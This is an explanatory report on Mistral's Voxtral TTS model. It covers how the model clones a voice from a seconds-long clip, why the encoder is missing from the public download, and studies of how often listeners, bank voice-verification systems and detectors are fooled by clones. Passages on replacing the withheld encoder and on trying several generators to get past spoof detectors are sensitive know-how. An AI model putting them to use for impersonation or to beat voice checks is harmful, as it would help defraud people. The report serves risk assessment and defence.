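# Voxtral TTS and the risk of voice-cloning fraud and impersonation

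## What Mistral released in March 2026

On 26 March 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model. It can read text aloud in a ready-made voice or imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's technical paper on the model, gives three seconds as the minimum length for that recording.

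That figure, and the fact that anyone could download the model for free, raised the question of voice scams. In these scams, someone calls or sends a voice message pretending to be another person, such as a relative in trouble or a manager who wants an urgent payment. Many people have a few seconds of speech on social media or in a voicemail greeting, which a scammer with a good cloning tool could use to make a convincing call.

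The downloadable version of Voxtral TTS cannot clone a new voice as released, because Mistral left out the encoder, the component that turns a recording into codes the model can use. It can generate speech only in the 20 voices that come with it. To clone any other voice with Voxtral TTS as supplied, a user has to send a recording to Mistral's servers. Much of the early coverage did not distinguish the downloadable model from this hosted service.

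### Cloning from a short clip

Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person. The speech can contain words the person never said, which makes cloning useful for both dubbing and fraud. Voxtral TTS clones voices zero-shot, meaning it can copy a voice that was absent from its training data from a short sample, called the reference clip, without further training. The user switches to another speaker by swapping the clip.

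Mistral has published several figures for how long the clip should be. Liu and colleagues give a range of 3 to 30 seconds. The launch announcement, Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), gives three seconds in one paragraph and 5 to 25 seconds in another. Mistral's developer documentation, *Text to Speech*, gives a minimum of "2–3 seconds". Three seconds is probably the minimum for cloning to work at all, with longer clips as the normal case. These differences matter little for fraud, since even the longest figure is only 30 seconds of speech.

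### The hosted service

Mistral runs the complete model on its own servers and sells access to it as a hosted service. Customers can use it through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, or through Mistral Studio, a website where people can try it. Studio users can pick one of Mistral's voices or record a new one. At launch the model also worked in Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot.

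A developer can clone a voice over the API in two ways. To save a voice for repeated use, the developer uploads an audio file with a display name, and the service returns an identifier that later requests can use in place of the recording, according to Mistral's *Voices*. Only the file and name are required; the speaker's language, gender and approximate age are optional. The developer can also attach a reference clip to a single request along with the text, without saving a voice first, according to Mistral's *Speech Generation*.

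At launch, Mistral charged $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. The processing speeds that Liu and colleagues report imply that 1,000 characters produce roughly 80 seconds of speech, so a five-minute script costs about six cents. At that price, cost would not be an obstacle for a business with a busy call centre or for a scammer.

Speed matters more for a telephone call, because a long silence before each reply reveals that the caller is a machine. Mistral advertises a delay of 70 milliseconds for a 10-second clip and 500 characters of text, but that covers only the model's processing. Mistral estimates that over the API, the first sound arrives after about 0.8 seconds in a raw audio format and about 3 seconds as an MP3. The 0.8-second delay is short enough for a slightly halting conversation, though a person or another program still has to supply the words.

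### The download

The second product is the open weights of Voxtral TTS. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and publishing them lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machine. Mistral put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under a licence that rules out commercial use. Mistral's file listing there, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, shows a folder of voice data for the presets and a single 8-gigabyte file, which holds about 4 billion parameters. Hugging Face has counted 86,736 downloads in a single month.

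A preset voice is one of the 20 ready-made voices in that folder. *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral's description accompanying the files, traces these voices to existing speech datasets. A user chooses a voice by name (such as "casual_male"), types a text and gets audio back. A scammer could use a preset voice to play an invented bank employee, but not to impersonate a victim's daughter.

vLLM is the open-source software that Mistral recommends for running the model. Its *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* gives the clearest account of the limit: a user who supplies a reference clip gets an error message because the public weights lack the encoder. Mistral was less direct. On Hugging Face, it listed "easy adaptation to new voices" among the model's features and, a few lines further down, sent readers to its Studio website for "voice customization". Its launch announcement described the download as "a model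 with several reference voices". A careful reader could work out the restriction from those phrases only if they already suspected it.

Many readers missed that the open version of Voxtral TTS does not include voice cloning. VentureBeat, which interviewed Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, about the launch, reported that the company was "releasing the full model weights". The Decoder's headline was *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices*. The trade publication Slator correctly reported in *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* that the open version has fixed voices and that customization is available only on Mistral's platform. Other free software can clone voices. In *TTS doesn't suck anymore*, the developer duarteocarmo compared Voxtral unfavourably with Qwen3-TTS, a Chinese model with open weights from January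 2026 that does clone voices.

Mistral could set conditions on use of the hosted service and cut someone off, because each request carries a customer's account key and the recording passes through Mistral's computers. It can't do either with downloaded weights, and it presents this as an advantage to businesses that handle sensitive recordings. "We don't see the data. We see nothing," Stock told VentureBeat, speaking of companies that run the models themselves. He also said that Mistral gives such companies the weights and helps customize them. He did not specify whether these private arrangements include the encoder, so some business customers may be able to clone voices on their own hardware.

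### Hardware

The downloadable model runs on equipment that many hobbyists own. Mistral specifies a single graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The vLLM project specifies 24 gigabytes, after measuring peak use of about 20.5 on a high-end consumer card. The model's weights take up only 8 gigabytes, so much of the remaining use is probably working memory that the software sets aside.

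Quantization lowers the memory requirement considerably further by storing each parameter with fewer digits, at some loss of precision. Stock told VentureBeat that a quantized version needs about three gigabytes of memory and runs on any laptop or smartphone, in real time even on very old chips. An outside developer's compressed copy, *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, supports the size claim. It is 2.67 gigabytes, includes the same 20 preset voices, and has a demonstration that runs entirely inside a web browser.

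Hardware is therefore a minor barrier to voice cloning. The main barrier is that the download lacks the encoder. With it, a person with an ordinary laptop could probably clone voices in private.

### Languages and intended uses

Voxtral TTS generates speech in nine languages (Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). The clip and the text can be in different languages. Given a French speaker's clip and an English text, the model produces English with a French accent, which Mistral says it did not explicitly train the model to do. Stock told VentureBeat that from 10 seconds of his voice and a text typed in German, the model produces German speech that sounds like him, including his accent. Mistral still advises developers to match the two languages for the best results. The accent could help or hurt an impersonator, depending on whether the person being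 copied would speak that way.

Mistral built the model for businesses, especially for voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with customers. In these agents, one model transcribes what the caller says, a language model writes a reply, and Voxtral TTS speaks it. The company's list of uses on Hugging Face starts with customer support and also includes sales, public services, logistics and in-car systems. Another use is translation. Slator reported that in a technical session on 2 April, Mistral chained three of its models to turn speech in one language into speech in another. Storytelling and game design were also mentioned as uses in Stock's interview.

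Some of these uses resemble the calls that worry people. For financial services, Mistral has a video demonstration of a voice agent carrying out "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities. In one of the sample texts in the launch announcement, the synthetic voice asks the listener for a full name and date of birth. A scammer posing as a bank would ask for the same details as a legitimate bank, so the wording of a call gives little help in telling them apart. As more companies adopt voice agents, a synthetic voice will also be a weaker sign that something is wrong.

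### From the first Voxtral models to the successor

Voxtral TTS was Mistral's first model that generates speech. The first Voxtral models, Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini, transcribe recordings and answer questions about them. Mistral's *Changelog* dates their release to 15 July 2025. Two improved transcription models followed on 4 February 2026.

Sources give different release dates for Voxtral TTS, and even Mistral's own pages are inconsistent. The company's announcement and changelog both give 23 March 2026, while the list of models on its legal website, Mistral's *Models*, gives 25 March. News reports give 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026), published that day, describes the release as happening "today", and VentureBeat places it on a Thursday morning, which matches 26 March. The earlier dates may reflect when Mistral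 prepared the pages.

On 20 October 2026, Mistral announced the model's successor, a text-to-speech model that covers more than 35 languages, as part of its *Voxtral 3* family. On 31 October, the company deprecated the March model and began directing developers to the new one, according to *Voxtral TTS*, the March model's page in Mistral's documentation.

Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model keeps working on the hosted service until a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Mistral gives six months' notice for models that had reached general availability, its term for finished products, and one month for previews. If Voxtral TTS had reached general availability, the hosted version should last until about the end of April 2027. The policy applies only to Mistral's servers, so copies of the weights that people have already downloaded will keep working after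 that, with their 20 voices.

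## How the model copies a voice, and the part missing from the download

Voxtral TTS builds speech in slices of 80 milliseconds. An encoder turns the reference clip into a series of whole numbers, called codes. A large neural network then continues the series to match the new text, and a decoder turns the new codes into sound. Suppose a customer of the hosted service uploads a three-second clip of a radio presenter and types "The train leaves at nine." Four components handle the request, and the sizes given below come from Mistral's launch announcement.

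| Component | Parameters | What it does | In the public download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | about 150 million | Turns the clip into codes | No |
| Main transformer | 3.4 billion | Predicts the content of each new slice from the clip and the text | Yes |
| Flow-matching model | 390 million | Fills in how each slice sounds | Yes |
| Decoder | about 150 million | Turns the new codes into audio | Yes |

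Mistral says the encoder and decoder are symmetric and have 300 million parameters in total, so each should have about 150 million.

### Turning the clip into codes

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, and Voxtral TTS works with 24,000 of them per second. The encoder is a neural network that shortens this list. According to Mistral's technical paper, *Voxtral TTS*, the encoder takes the measurements in blocks of 240, each covering a hundredth of a second. It then halves the number of blocks three times, which leaves 12.5 blocks, called frames, per second. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds, less than a typical syllable.

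For each frame, the encoder first produces 292 numbers that can take any value. The main transformer needs codes from a fixed set, so the encoder rounds them. It compares the first 256 numbers, as a group, with 8,192 stored patterns and keeps only the index of the closest pattern, which is the content code. It rounds each of the other 36 numbers to one of 21 evenly spaced levels, which gives 36 sound codes. One frame of speech therefore becomes 37 codes.

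The content code mostly carries the words. The sound codes carry the rest, including pitch, the timbre that distinguishes two people singing the same note, and the echo of the room. Mistral encouraged this division during training by penalising the encoder when its content codes strayed from the internal representation of the same words in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The sound codes had no such constraint, so they could hold whatever else the decoder needed to rebuild the recording. The division is probably imperfect, since nothing in the training prevents a content code from carrying some trace of the speaker.

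Mistral trained the encoder and decoder together to compress recordings and rebuild them, while training other networks to distinguish the rebuilt versions from the originals. The resulting codes are specific to this pair and to the networks that Mistral later trained on them, so Voxtral TTS could not use codes from another speech model's encoder.

The presenter's three-second clip contains 37.5 frames. At 37 codes each, that comes to about 1,390 codes. Storing a choice among 8,192 patterns takes 13 bits, and storing a choice among 21 levels takes about 4.4, so the data rate is:

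12.5 × (13 + 36 × 4.39) ≈ 2,140 bits per second, or 2.14 kilobits

Three seconds at that rate take up about 800 bytes, the size of about 130 English words in plain text. The raw recording, at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per measurement, takes up 3 × 24,000 × 2 = 144,000 bytes, or 180 times as much. The content codes use about 60 of the 800 bytes, and the other 740 describe how the presenter sounded.

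Compression on this scale loses some of the voice. When Mistral's researchers passed test recordings through the encoder and then directly through the decoder, the results scored 0.843 for speaker similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Predicting the new speech

The main part of Voxtral TTS is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Mistral started with Ministral 3B, one of its text models, and trained it further to handle speech codes as well as words.

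The sequence begins with the presenter's clip. For each frame, the software looks up the 37 codes in tables of learned values and adds the results, so each frame enters the transformer as a single item. The whole clip takes up only about 38 places in the sequence, and the typed sentence comes next. The model doesn't need a transcript of the clip, so the customer can supply a recording without knowing what the presenter is saying in it.

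The transformer then works out the first new frame. It produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that reflects the text, the voice in the clip and any speech generated so far. The model uses the hidden state to calculate a probability for each of the 8,192 content codes and for one extra marker that ends the speech. It selects a code, the flow-matching model adds the sound codes, and the completed frame joins the sequence as input for the next one. If the sentence about the train lasts two seconds, this loop runs 25 times.

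Each frame depends on all the earlier ones, which helps keep the voice and rhythm consistent through a sentence but also lets mistakes build up. An early version of the model sometimes skipped words or grew much quieter as it went on, and Mistral reduced both problems with another round of training.

### Filling in the sound

The content code largely determines what the presenter's voice says in an 80-millisecond slice, but not exactly how it sounds. Many versions are acceptable, because nobody says a word exactly the same way twice. A network that has to give a single best guess tends to average them, and averaged speech sounds dull.

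Flow matching deals with this by starting from random numbers and gradually moving them towards a plausible result. Different starting numbers can lead to different but equally natural results.

To train the flow-matching model, the software takes the 36 sound values of a frame of real speech and pairs them with 36 random numbers. It treats each set as a point in space and draws a straight line from the random point to the real one. It then picks a spot on the line, and the model uses the hidden state to predict the direction of travel from there. After training on many frames, the model can estimate a useful direction from almost any spot.

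Suppose one of the 36 values starts at a random number, −0.9, and the real value is 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so eight equal steps of 0.15 would cover it. When the model generates new speech, there is no real value to aim for, so the model estimates a direction, moves an eighth of the way, and makes a new estimate from the new position. After eight steps, the software rounds each of the 36 values to the nearest of the 21 levels, which completes the frame.

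At each step, the model actually makes two estimates. One uses the hidden state, and the other uses a row of zeros in its place, which amounts to a guess about speech in general. The software combines them as follows:

direction = 1.2 × (estimate with the hidden state) − 0.2 × (estimate without it)

This pushes the result a little closer to the particular voice and text. It also doubles the calculations per frame from 8 to 16, which probably explains why Mistral's announcement gives 16 and the technical paper gives 8.

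The choice of 1.2 affects how closely the model copies a voice. In tests described in *Voxtral TTS*, raising the number improved most automatic scores, including speaker similarity, but human listeners found that the speech followed the clip so closely that it missed emotions implied by the text. Mistral's researchers settled on 1.2, which they found best for high-quality audio such as professional recordings, and added that recordings made in everyday conditions might benefit from a higher value. A clip from someone's social media video would usually be recorded in such conditions, so the default setting may copy it less closely than it copies a studio recording.

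Mistral also tried a method that predicts the sound codes one after another. It takes 36 steps per frame, compared with 8 for flow matching, and human evaluators rated its speech lower, especially for expressiveness.

### Turning the codes back into audio

The decoder reverses the encoder's work by expanding the 37 codes of each frame into 1,920 measurements of air pressure, which make up 80 milliseconds of sound.

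The software passes frames to the decoder in batches while the main transformer is still working on later words, which lets the hosted service start playing speech in under a second. Each batch repeats a few earlier frames to keep the joins smooth. The model can generate up to two minutes of audio in one go, and Mistral's API joins passages together for longer scripts.

The customer ends up with a recording in which the presenter's voice announces a train, and none of the model's parameters have changed.

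### Why three seconds is enough

Eight hundred bytes are enough here because training gave the model a detailed picture of how human voices vary. The clip only has to select one voice from that range, which takes far less data than describing a voice from scratch. Similarly, a postcode can identify a street in a few characters because the postal service already has the map.

The model learned to use clips this way from its training examples. According to *Voxtral TTS*, each example had a voice clip, the text of another passage and a recording of that passage. The model received the clip and the text, and was scored only on how well it predicted the codes of the recording. To do well, it had to use the clip to predict how the speaker would sound saying something else.

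This is possible because one feature of a voice often helps predict others. A long vocal tract lowers the resonances of every vowel, so hearing one vowel gives a good idea of how the others sound. Accents also follow patterns, so the way someone pronounces "car" is a strong clue to how they pronounce "park". A model that has learned such patterns from many speakers can fill in most of what a short clip leaves out.

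A rough calculation also suggests that 800 bytes is more than enough to tell one speaker from another. The codes for a three-second clip contain about 6,400 bits, while giving every person on Earth a different number takes only 33. A voice is harder to describe than a serial number, and much of the space is used for the particular words in the clip and the sound of the room, but that still leaves plenty for identifying the speaker.

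Mistral's results suggest that the model's ability to copy voices comes from the main stage of training. The company then ran a second stage, called direct preference optimization, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse outputs. This stage was meant to improve speaker similarity, among other qualities, but it changed speaker similarity by no more than 0.01. It did cut the rate of wrong words in German from about 4% to under 1%.

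A short clip has limits. Three seconds of calm speech contain no shouting, laughing or crying, so the model has to infer from similar voices how the speaker would sound doing these things, and it may be wrong. The clip also sets the mood. Voxtral TTS accepts no separate instructions about emotion, and Mistral's documentation describes the clip itself as the instruction. When the company's researchers wanted angry speech for a test, they used an angry clip of the same speaker. A scammer imitating a relative in distress will rarely have a recording of that person in distress, but the model can partly make up for this because it also infers emotion from the wording of the text.

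A longer clip gives the model more information about the voice, but the codes for a 30-second clip, the maximum in the technical paper, take up only about 8,000 bytes.

### What the download leaves out

The public files contain everything after the first step. By parameter count, the missing encoder makes up about 4% of the full model.

The 20 preset voices work because they don't need the encoder. Mistral supplies them in a folder named "voice_embedding", which suggests that it processed 20 recordings in advance and published the results in a form the main transformer can use directly. The downloaded model imitates these 20 speakers in much the same way as the hosted model imitates the radio presenter. It can still copy a voice, but it lacks the encoder needed to process a recording of a new one.

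According to vLLM's usage guide, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, trying to clone a voice with the downloaded model produces an error saying that the operation "requires encoder weights which are not available in the open-source checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). The guide describes cloning as "gated upstream", meaning that the restriction comes from Mistral's files, not from vLLM's software.

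Several of Mistral's descriptions of the model are hard to reconcile with this, including the "easy adaptation to new voices" it advertises on Hugging Face. The abstract of *Voxtral TTS* opens with the model's ability to work from three seconds of audio and ends with "We release the model weights", without mentioning an exception. On the product page *Speech intelligence that passes the human test*, Mistral promises companies that run the models themselves "Full control over every component in the pipeline". In the company's documentation, the model's page, also titled *Voxtral TTS*, lists voice cloning as a feature directly above the entry for the public weights.

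Each of these statements is true of the complete model or of most of the weights, but together they help explain the mistaken coverage. The omission also prevents outside researchers from reproducing Mistral's published voice-cloning results with the public files alone, because those results come from the complete model. They have to send recordings to the hosted service, where Mistral can change or retire the model.

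### Why Mistral may have withheld the encoder

Mistral gives no reason for omitting the encoder in its launch announcement, technical paper or Hugging Face description. Saving space is an unlikely motive, because the encoder would add only about 300 megabytes to an 8-gigabyte download. The two plausible explanations are safety and business.

The safety explanation is that Mistral wanted to keep cloning on its hosted service, where it can cut off customers who misuse it. The encoder is the natural part to withhold because, without it, the model can still read text aloud for ordinary uses but cannot readily impersonate a chosen person.

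Mistral's public statements offer little support for the idea that it withheld the component to prevent fraud. That motive would reflect well on the company, so it would have had good reason to mention it. The line on responsible use on the Hugging Face page is only an instruction to obey the law and avoid misuse. Mistral also advertises its hosted service on the product page with the words "Replicate any voice from a sample as short as 3 seconds". A company could promote a version it controls and still worry about uncontrolled copies, so this evidence is weak.

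The business explanation is that Mistral can charge for cloning. VentureBeat (2026) described Mistral's strategy as using open weights to attract developers, then earning money from its platform, customization and infrastructure. A free model with 20 fixed voices fits that strategy because developers can judge the quality of the speech, but have to become customers if they want a voice of their own. The licence is also consistent with this explanation, as Slator noted that Mistral had allowed commercial use of its earlier Voxtral models but not of this one.

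*Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) points out that Mistral published no weights for its next release, the Voxtral 3 family, launched in October 2026. The French site Le Recul checked the licences of all four models in the family and found that none was available to download, a first for the Voxtral range. Three of the four only transcribe speech and cannot imitate anyone, so fear of impersonation would not explain why Mistral withheld them. The company also introduced a premium form of cloning called Pro Voice, which it says needs 30 minutes of audio and reproduces a speaker's character and emotional range more accurately.

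On balance, the business explanation has more support. But a decision in October is only indirect evidence about a decision in March, and both motives may have contributed.

Mistral's reason for withholding the encoder could affect whether it publishes it later. If the aim was to prevent fraud, that reason will still apply after the hosted version of the March model closes. If the aim was to protect sales, the reason will weaken as customers move to Voxtral 3, because publishing the encoder would then cost the company less.

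### How strong the barrier is

Leaving out the encoder makes misuse harder, because someone who wants to clone a voice in private has to find a different tool or replace the missing part. The error message will probably stop most people who try the model out of curiosity and some would-be scammers, particularly those with little technical skill.

The missing encoder is unlikely to prevent voice cloning permanently. Outside developers have reported substitutes for it, and any that works could be used indefinitely with copies people have already downloaded. A company that keeps an entire model on its own servers avoids this problem, so Voxtral 3 is better protected in this respect than its predecessor.

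Scammers also have little need to overcome the barrier, because other free models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, include cloning. On the hosted service, protection against misuse depends on what Mistral checks before it accepts a recording and how it responds to complaints.

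## Whether people and software can tell a copy from the speaker

In Mistral's own test, listeners usually preferred voices cloned with Voxtral TTS to those from a leading competitor. They were choosing between two copies, so the result gives little idea of how often a copy would pass for the real person. Experiments with other cloning tools suggest that people fail to detect a large share of good clones. Detection software can do much better, but mainly on fakes from generators similar to those in its training data.

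### Mistral's cloning test

The technical paper *Voxtral TTS* describes a test in which Mistral's researchers compared the model with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a rival from a company that sells speech generation and voice cloning online. The researchers collected high-quality recordings of two well-known speakers in each of Voxtral TTS's nine languages. They gave both models short clips of these speakers and used a set of 60 texts to generate speech from each model. Native speakers then compared the results without knowing which model had produced which, judging how closely each version resembled the clip and how natural and expressive it sounded. They could call one version slightly or much better, or mark both as good or both as bad.

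Voxtral TTS won 68.4% of these comparisons. Press reports at launch gave the figure as 69.9%, which VentureBeat attributed to Mistral's evaluations. The company may have extended or rerun the test before it published the paper. The results varied widely by language. The table lists them with the paper's automatic scores for speaker similarity.

| Language | Comparisons Voxtral TTS won against Flash v2.5 | Similarity: Voxtral TTS | Similarity: Flash v2.5 | Similarity: ElevenLabs v3 |
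|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 72.9% | 0.746 | 0.539 | 0.546 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 0.720 | 0.598 | 0.397 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.786 | 0.489 | 0.484 |
| French | 54.4% | 0.587 | 0.378 | 0.339 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.721 | 0.489 | 0.457 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 0.839 | 0.679 | 0.707 |
| Italian | 57.1% | 0.739 | 0.485 | 0.527 |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 0.785 | 0.642 | 0.571 |
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.762 | 0.541 | 0.443 |

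VentureBeat reported that three annotators took part. If three people each judged all 60 texts in a language, its win rate is based on at most 180 votes, and chance could move it by about seven percentage points either way. Dutch and French are therefore close to a draw, while the lead in Spanish is far too large to be due to chance. But each language had only two speakers, so a result may depend more on those two voices than on the language.

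The choice of comparison model also matters. Flash v2.5 is ElevenLabs' fast model. Its premium model is the slower v3, and Mistral's paper has no human comparison of cloned voices against it. In a separate test of ready-made voices, where the models had to infer emotion from the text, Voxtral TTS won 55.4% of comparisons against v3 but only 37.1% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. Voxtral TTS was thus competitive in early 2026, but probably not the most natural-sounding model available.

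The annotators gave one overall verdict, which mixes likeness with general quality. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a paper on a cloning system for talking videos, shows that listeners can prefer the quality of a clone that sounds less like the speaker. One version of that system gave the speaker's voice a studio sound. Against a rival from the company Inworld, it won between 63.5% and 70.9% of the decided votes on four questions, including naturalness and clarity, but only 44.9% on similarity to the original recording.

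### What the similarity score means

Mistral's automatic scores do isolate likeness, and they favour Voxtral TTS over both ElevenLabs models in all nine languages. To calculate them, Mistral used a separate neural network called ECAPA-TDNN, which researchers developed for recognising speakers. The network turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Treating the clip's list as *a* and the generated speech's list as *b*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

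similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation involves no listeners, so the English score of 0.786 does not mean that the clone would fool 79% of them.

A score also means little unless the reader knows which network produced it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a network of the type Mistral used. The English clones score about as high as those real recordings, and the French ones score just below that range. But in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a different network to find pairs of different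 people with similar voices. Those pairs also averaged 0.6, though human listeners rarely confused them.

The score also depends on the test recordings. Voxtral TTS scored 0.628 on a second collection, SEED-TTS, well below its English score on the first. All three models scored lowest in French among the nine languages tested. The French recordings may have been hard to match, so Voxtral TTS's French score of 0.587 is weak evidence that French speakers are safer from cloning.

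The scores are also a poor guide to what listeners prefer. Voxtral TTS led Flash v2.5 by almost the same margin in French (0.21) and Spanish (0.22), but listeners preferred it in 54.4% of comparisons in French and 87.8% in Spanish. The two kinds of test used different speakers and texts, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Neither measure shows how well a scam victim could tell whether a voice belongs to the real person. Mistral's annotators only chose between two synthetic clips, and one would win even if both sounded obviously artificial or both were perfect copies. The annotators also listened to clean audio, without the loss of detail on a phone line, and had not just heard that a relative was in trouble.

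### Whether listeners mistake a clone for the speaker

Barrington and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to an impersonation call. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States, using recordings of two prompts from each. Then 304 listeners, whose instructions did not mention AI, heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both.

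When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs, compared with 100% when both clips were real recordings of one speaker. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so the listeners were not answering "same" every time.

A second group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, but also labelled about a third of the real recordings as AI. The test with pairs of clips is probably a better guide to fraud, because a victim usually wonders who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic.

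In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted speech and 76.7% on unscripted speech. Longer clips were also somewhat easier to judge, though the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of speech type. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to draw out a longer conversation. Many participants had relied on background noise, but it did not help them.

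*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found even weaker performance. The researchers cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each, and asked 50 British listeners to sort the clones from recordings of the same speakers. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. Statistically, they could not tell the two apart. When the researchers repeated the test with another 50 people and added a third group of voices, the figures were 70% for the clones and 72% for the real voices.

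Those added voices were synthetic but did not copy anyone in particular, and listeners labelled only 39% of them as human. Copying a real person seems to have made the speech more believable, at least with ElevenLabs' tools at the time. Lavan and colleagues also made the task harder by removing breaths and background noise from all the recordings, real and synthetic, and regenerating clones that had obvious faults. A scammer can do the same when preparing a voice message, but not during a live conversation.

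Both experiments used models from ElevenLabs, whose fast model lost to Voxtral TTS in Mistral's comparison. It is therefore reasonable to expect good clones from Voxtral TTS to fool listeners at similar rates. This is only a rough expectation, too rough to give a percentage, because the ElevenLabs models and the kinds of test differed.

Listeners did somewhat better in a test with a wider range of generators. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with speech from 138 systems. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes. They did worst on commercial services, at 61.3%, and on systems that generate speech codes one after another, as Voxtral TTS's main transformer does, at 65.9%. They recognised 76.8% of the fakes from flow-matching systems. Voxtral TTS also uses flow matching, so these figures don't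 show how often listeners would recognise its fakes.

The players could replay each clip, knew that fakes were common, and learned the right answer after every round. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. A person answering the phone has none of these advantages. But the game showed easily recognised systems less often, which made the average fake harder to detect than if every system had appeared equally often.

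Players correctly identified 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. Players were more suspicious of real speech than before, and in everyday life that could lead someone to hang up on a relative who needs help.

Few experiments use scam scripts. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote short openings for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, including hesitations such as "um", and had both people and an AI service read them. Twenty-two participants judged 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most participants labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI.

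This result is striking, but it rests on only two human voices and two synthetic ones, and the human speakers may have sounded stilted because they were reading aloud. The synthetic voices were also stock voices, so the experiment is more relevant to a fake bank employee than to a cloned relative. In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues also found that listeners did only marginally better than chance in a preliminary test of recent synthetic voices.

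None of these experiments tested people on the voice of someone close to them, which is what a family-emergency scam imitates. A parent knows a child's speech far better than a participant knows a stranger's, and may notice a wrong rhythm or an unlikely phrase. But the participants were concentrating on the voices, and Barrington and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention in real situations and be easier to fool. Fear and a poor phone line would probably make them even easier to fool. It is unclear whether knowing the voice outweighs these disadvantages, so the published error rates are at best a rough guide to such calls.

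### Voice checks at banks and in the home

Speaker verification software, which some banks use to confirm a caller's identity by voice, faces a similar problem. The customer first records a sample, which the system turns into a list of numbers. On later calls, the system does the same with the caller's speech and accepts the caller if the similarity score between the two lists is above a threshold. The method is designed to tell one person from another, and a good clone has many of the features it uses to do so.

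Hong and colleagues tested whether a voice-verification model would accept clones of 50 Mandarin speakers. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each person, and set the verification model's threshold to let through only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. The model accepted 43.1% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. The researchers describe training the verification model themselves, so the rate at a particular bank could be higher or lower, although the paper presents the result as a weakness of commercial services.

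The clones in that study had average similarity scores between 0.558 and 0.679, lower than most of Mistral's scores for Voxtral TTS. The two sets of scores are only loosely comparable, so the difference is only weak evidence that Voxtral clones would pass even more often. Mistral compared each clone with the clip the model had copied, including the sound of the room, while a bank compares a caller with a recording from another day and perhaps another telephone. The networks that computed the scores share a design but may have been trained differently.

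Consumer devices did better in one test. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues played synthetic voices to Apple, Amazon and Google home assistants that had learned their owner's voice. In a repeated trial with two voices from the cloning model XTTS, the assistants made only 3 errors in 100 attempts. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker may partly explain this result. In earlier trials, one device had failed to respond even to a recording of its real owner, so a rejection doesn't prove that the software recognised a clone.

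The same study found that the assistants checked the speaker's voice only during the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and then accepted commands in anyone's voice. Even a device that rejected every clone could therefore carry out a stranger's request once its owner had woken it.

Banks and device makers can add a detector that checks whether speech is synthetic before comparing voices. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), one such combination had error rates of about 1% to 3% on synthetic speech from four zero-shot text-to-speech systems, but 22% to 24% on speech from a fifth. An attacker could therefore try several tools to find one that gets past the checks.

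### How detectors cope with new generators

A detector looks for traces that speech generation leaves in audio by accident, not for a watermark, which the generator's maker adds deliberately. It gives each recording a score, and its operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often summarise performance with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. A rate of zero is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

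Detectors can be very accurate on fakes from the systems they were trained on and much less accurate on others. Many studies report accuracy close to 99%, but *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hîji and colleagues) points out that they usually take the training and test fakes from the same generators. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning systems in its training data and 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. The second test used only 326 recordings, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

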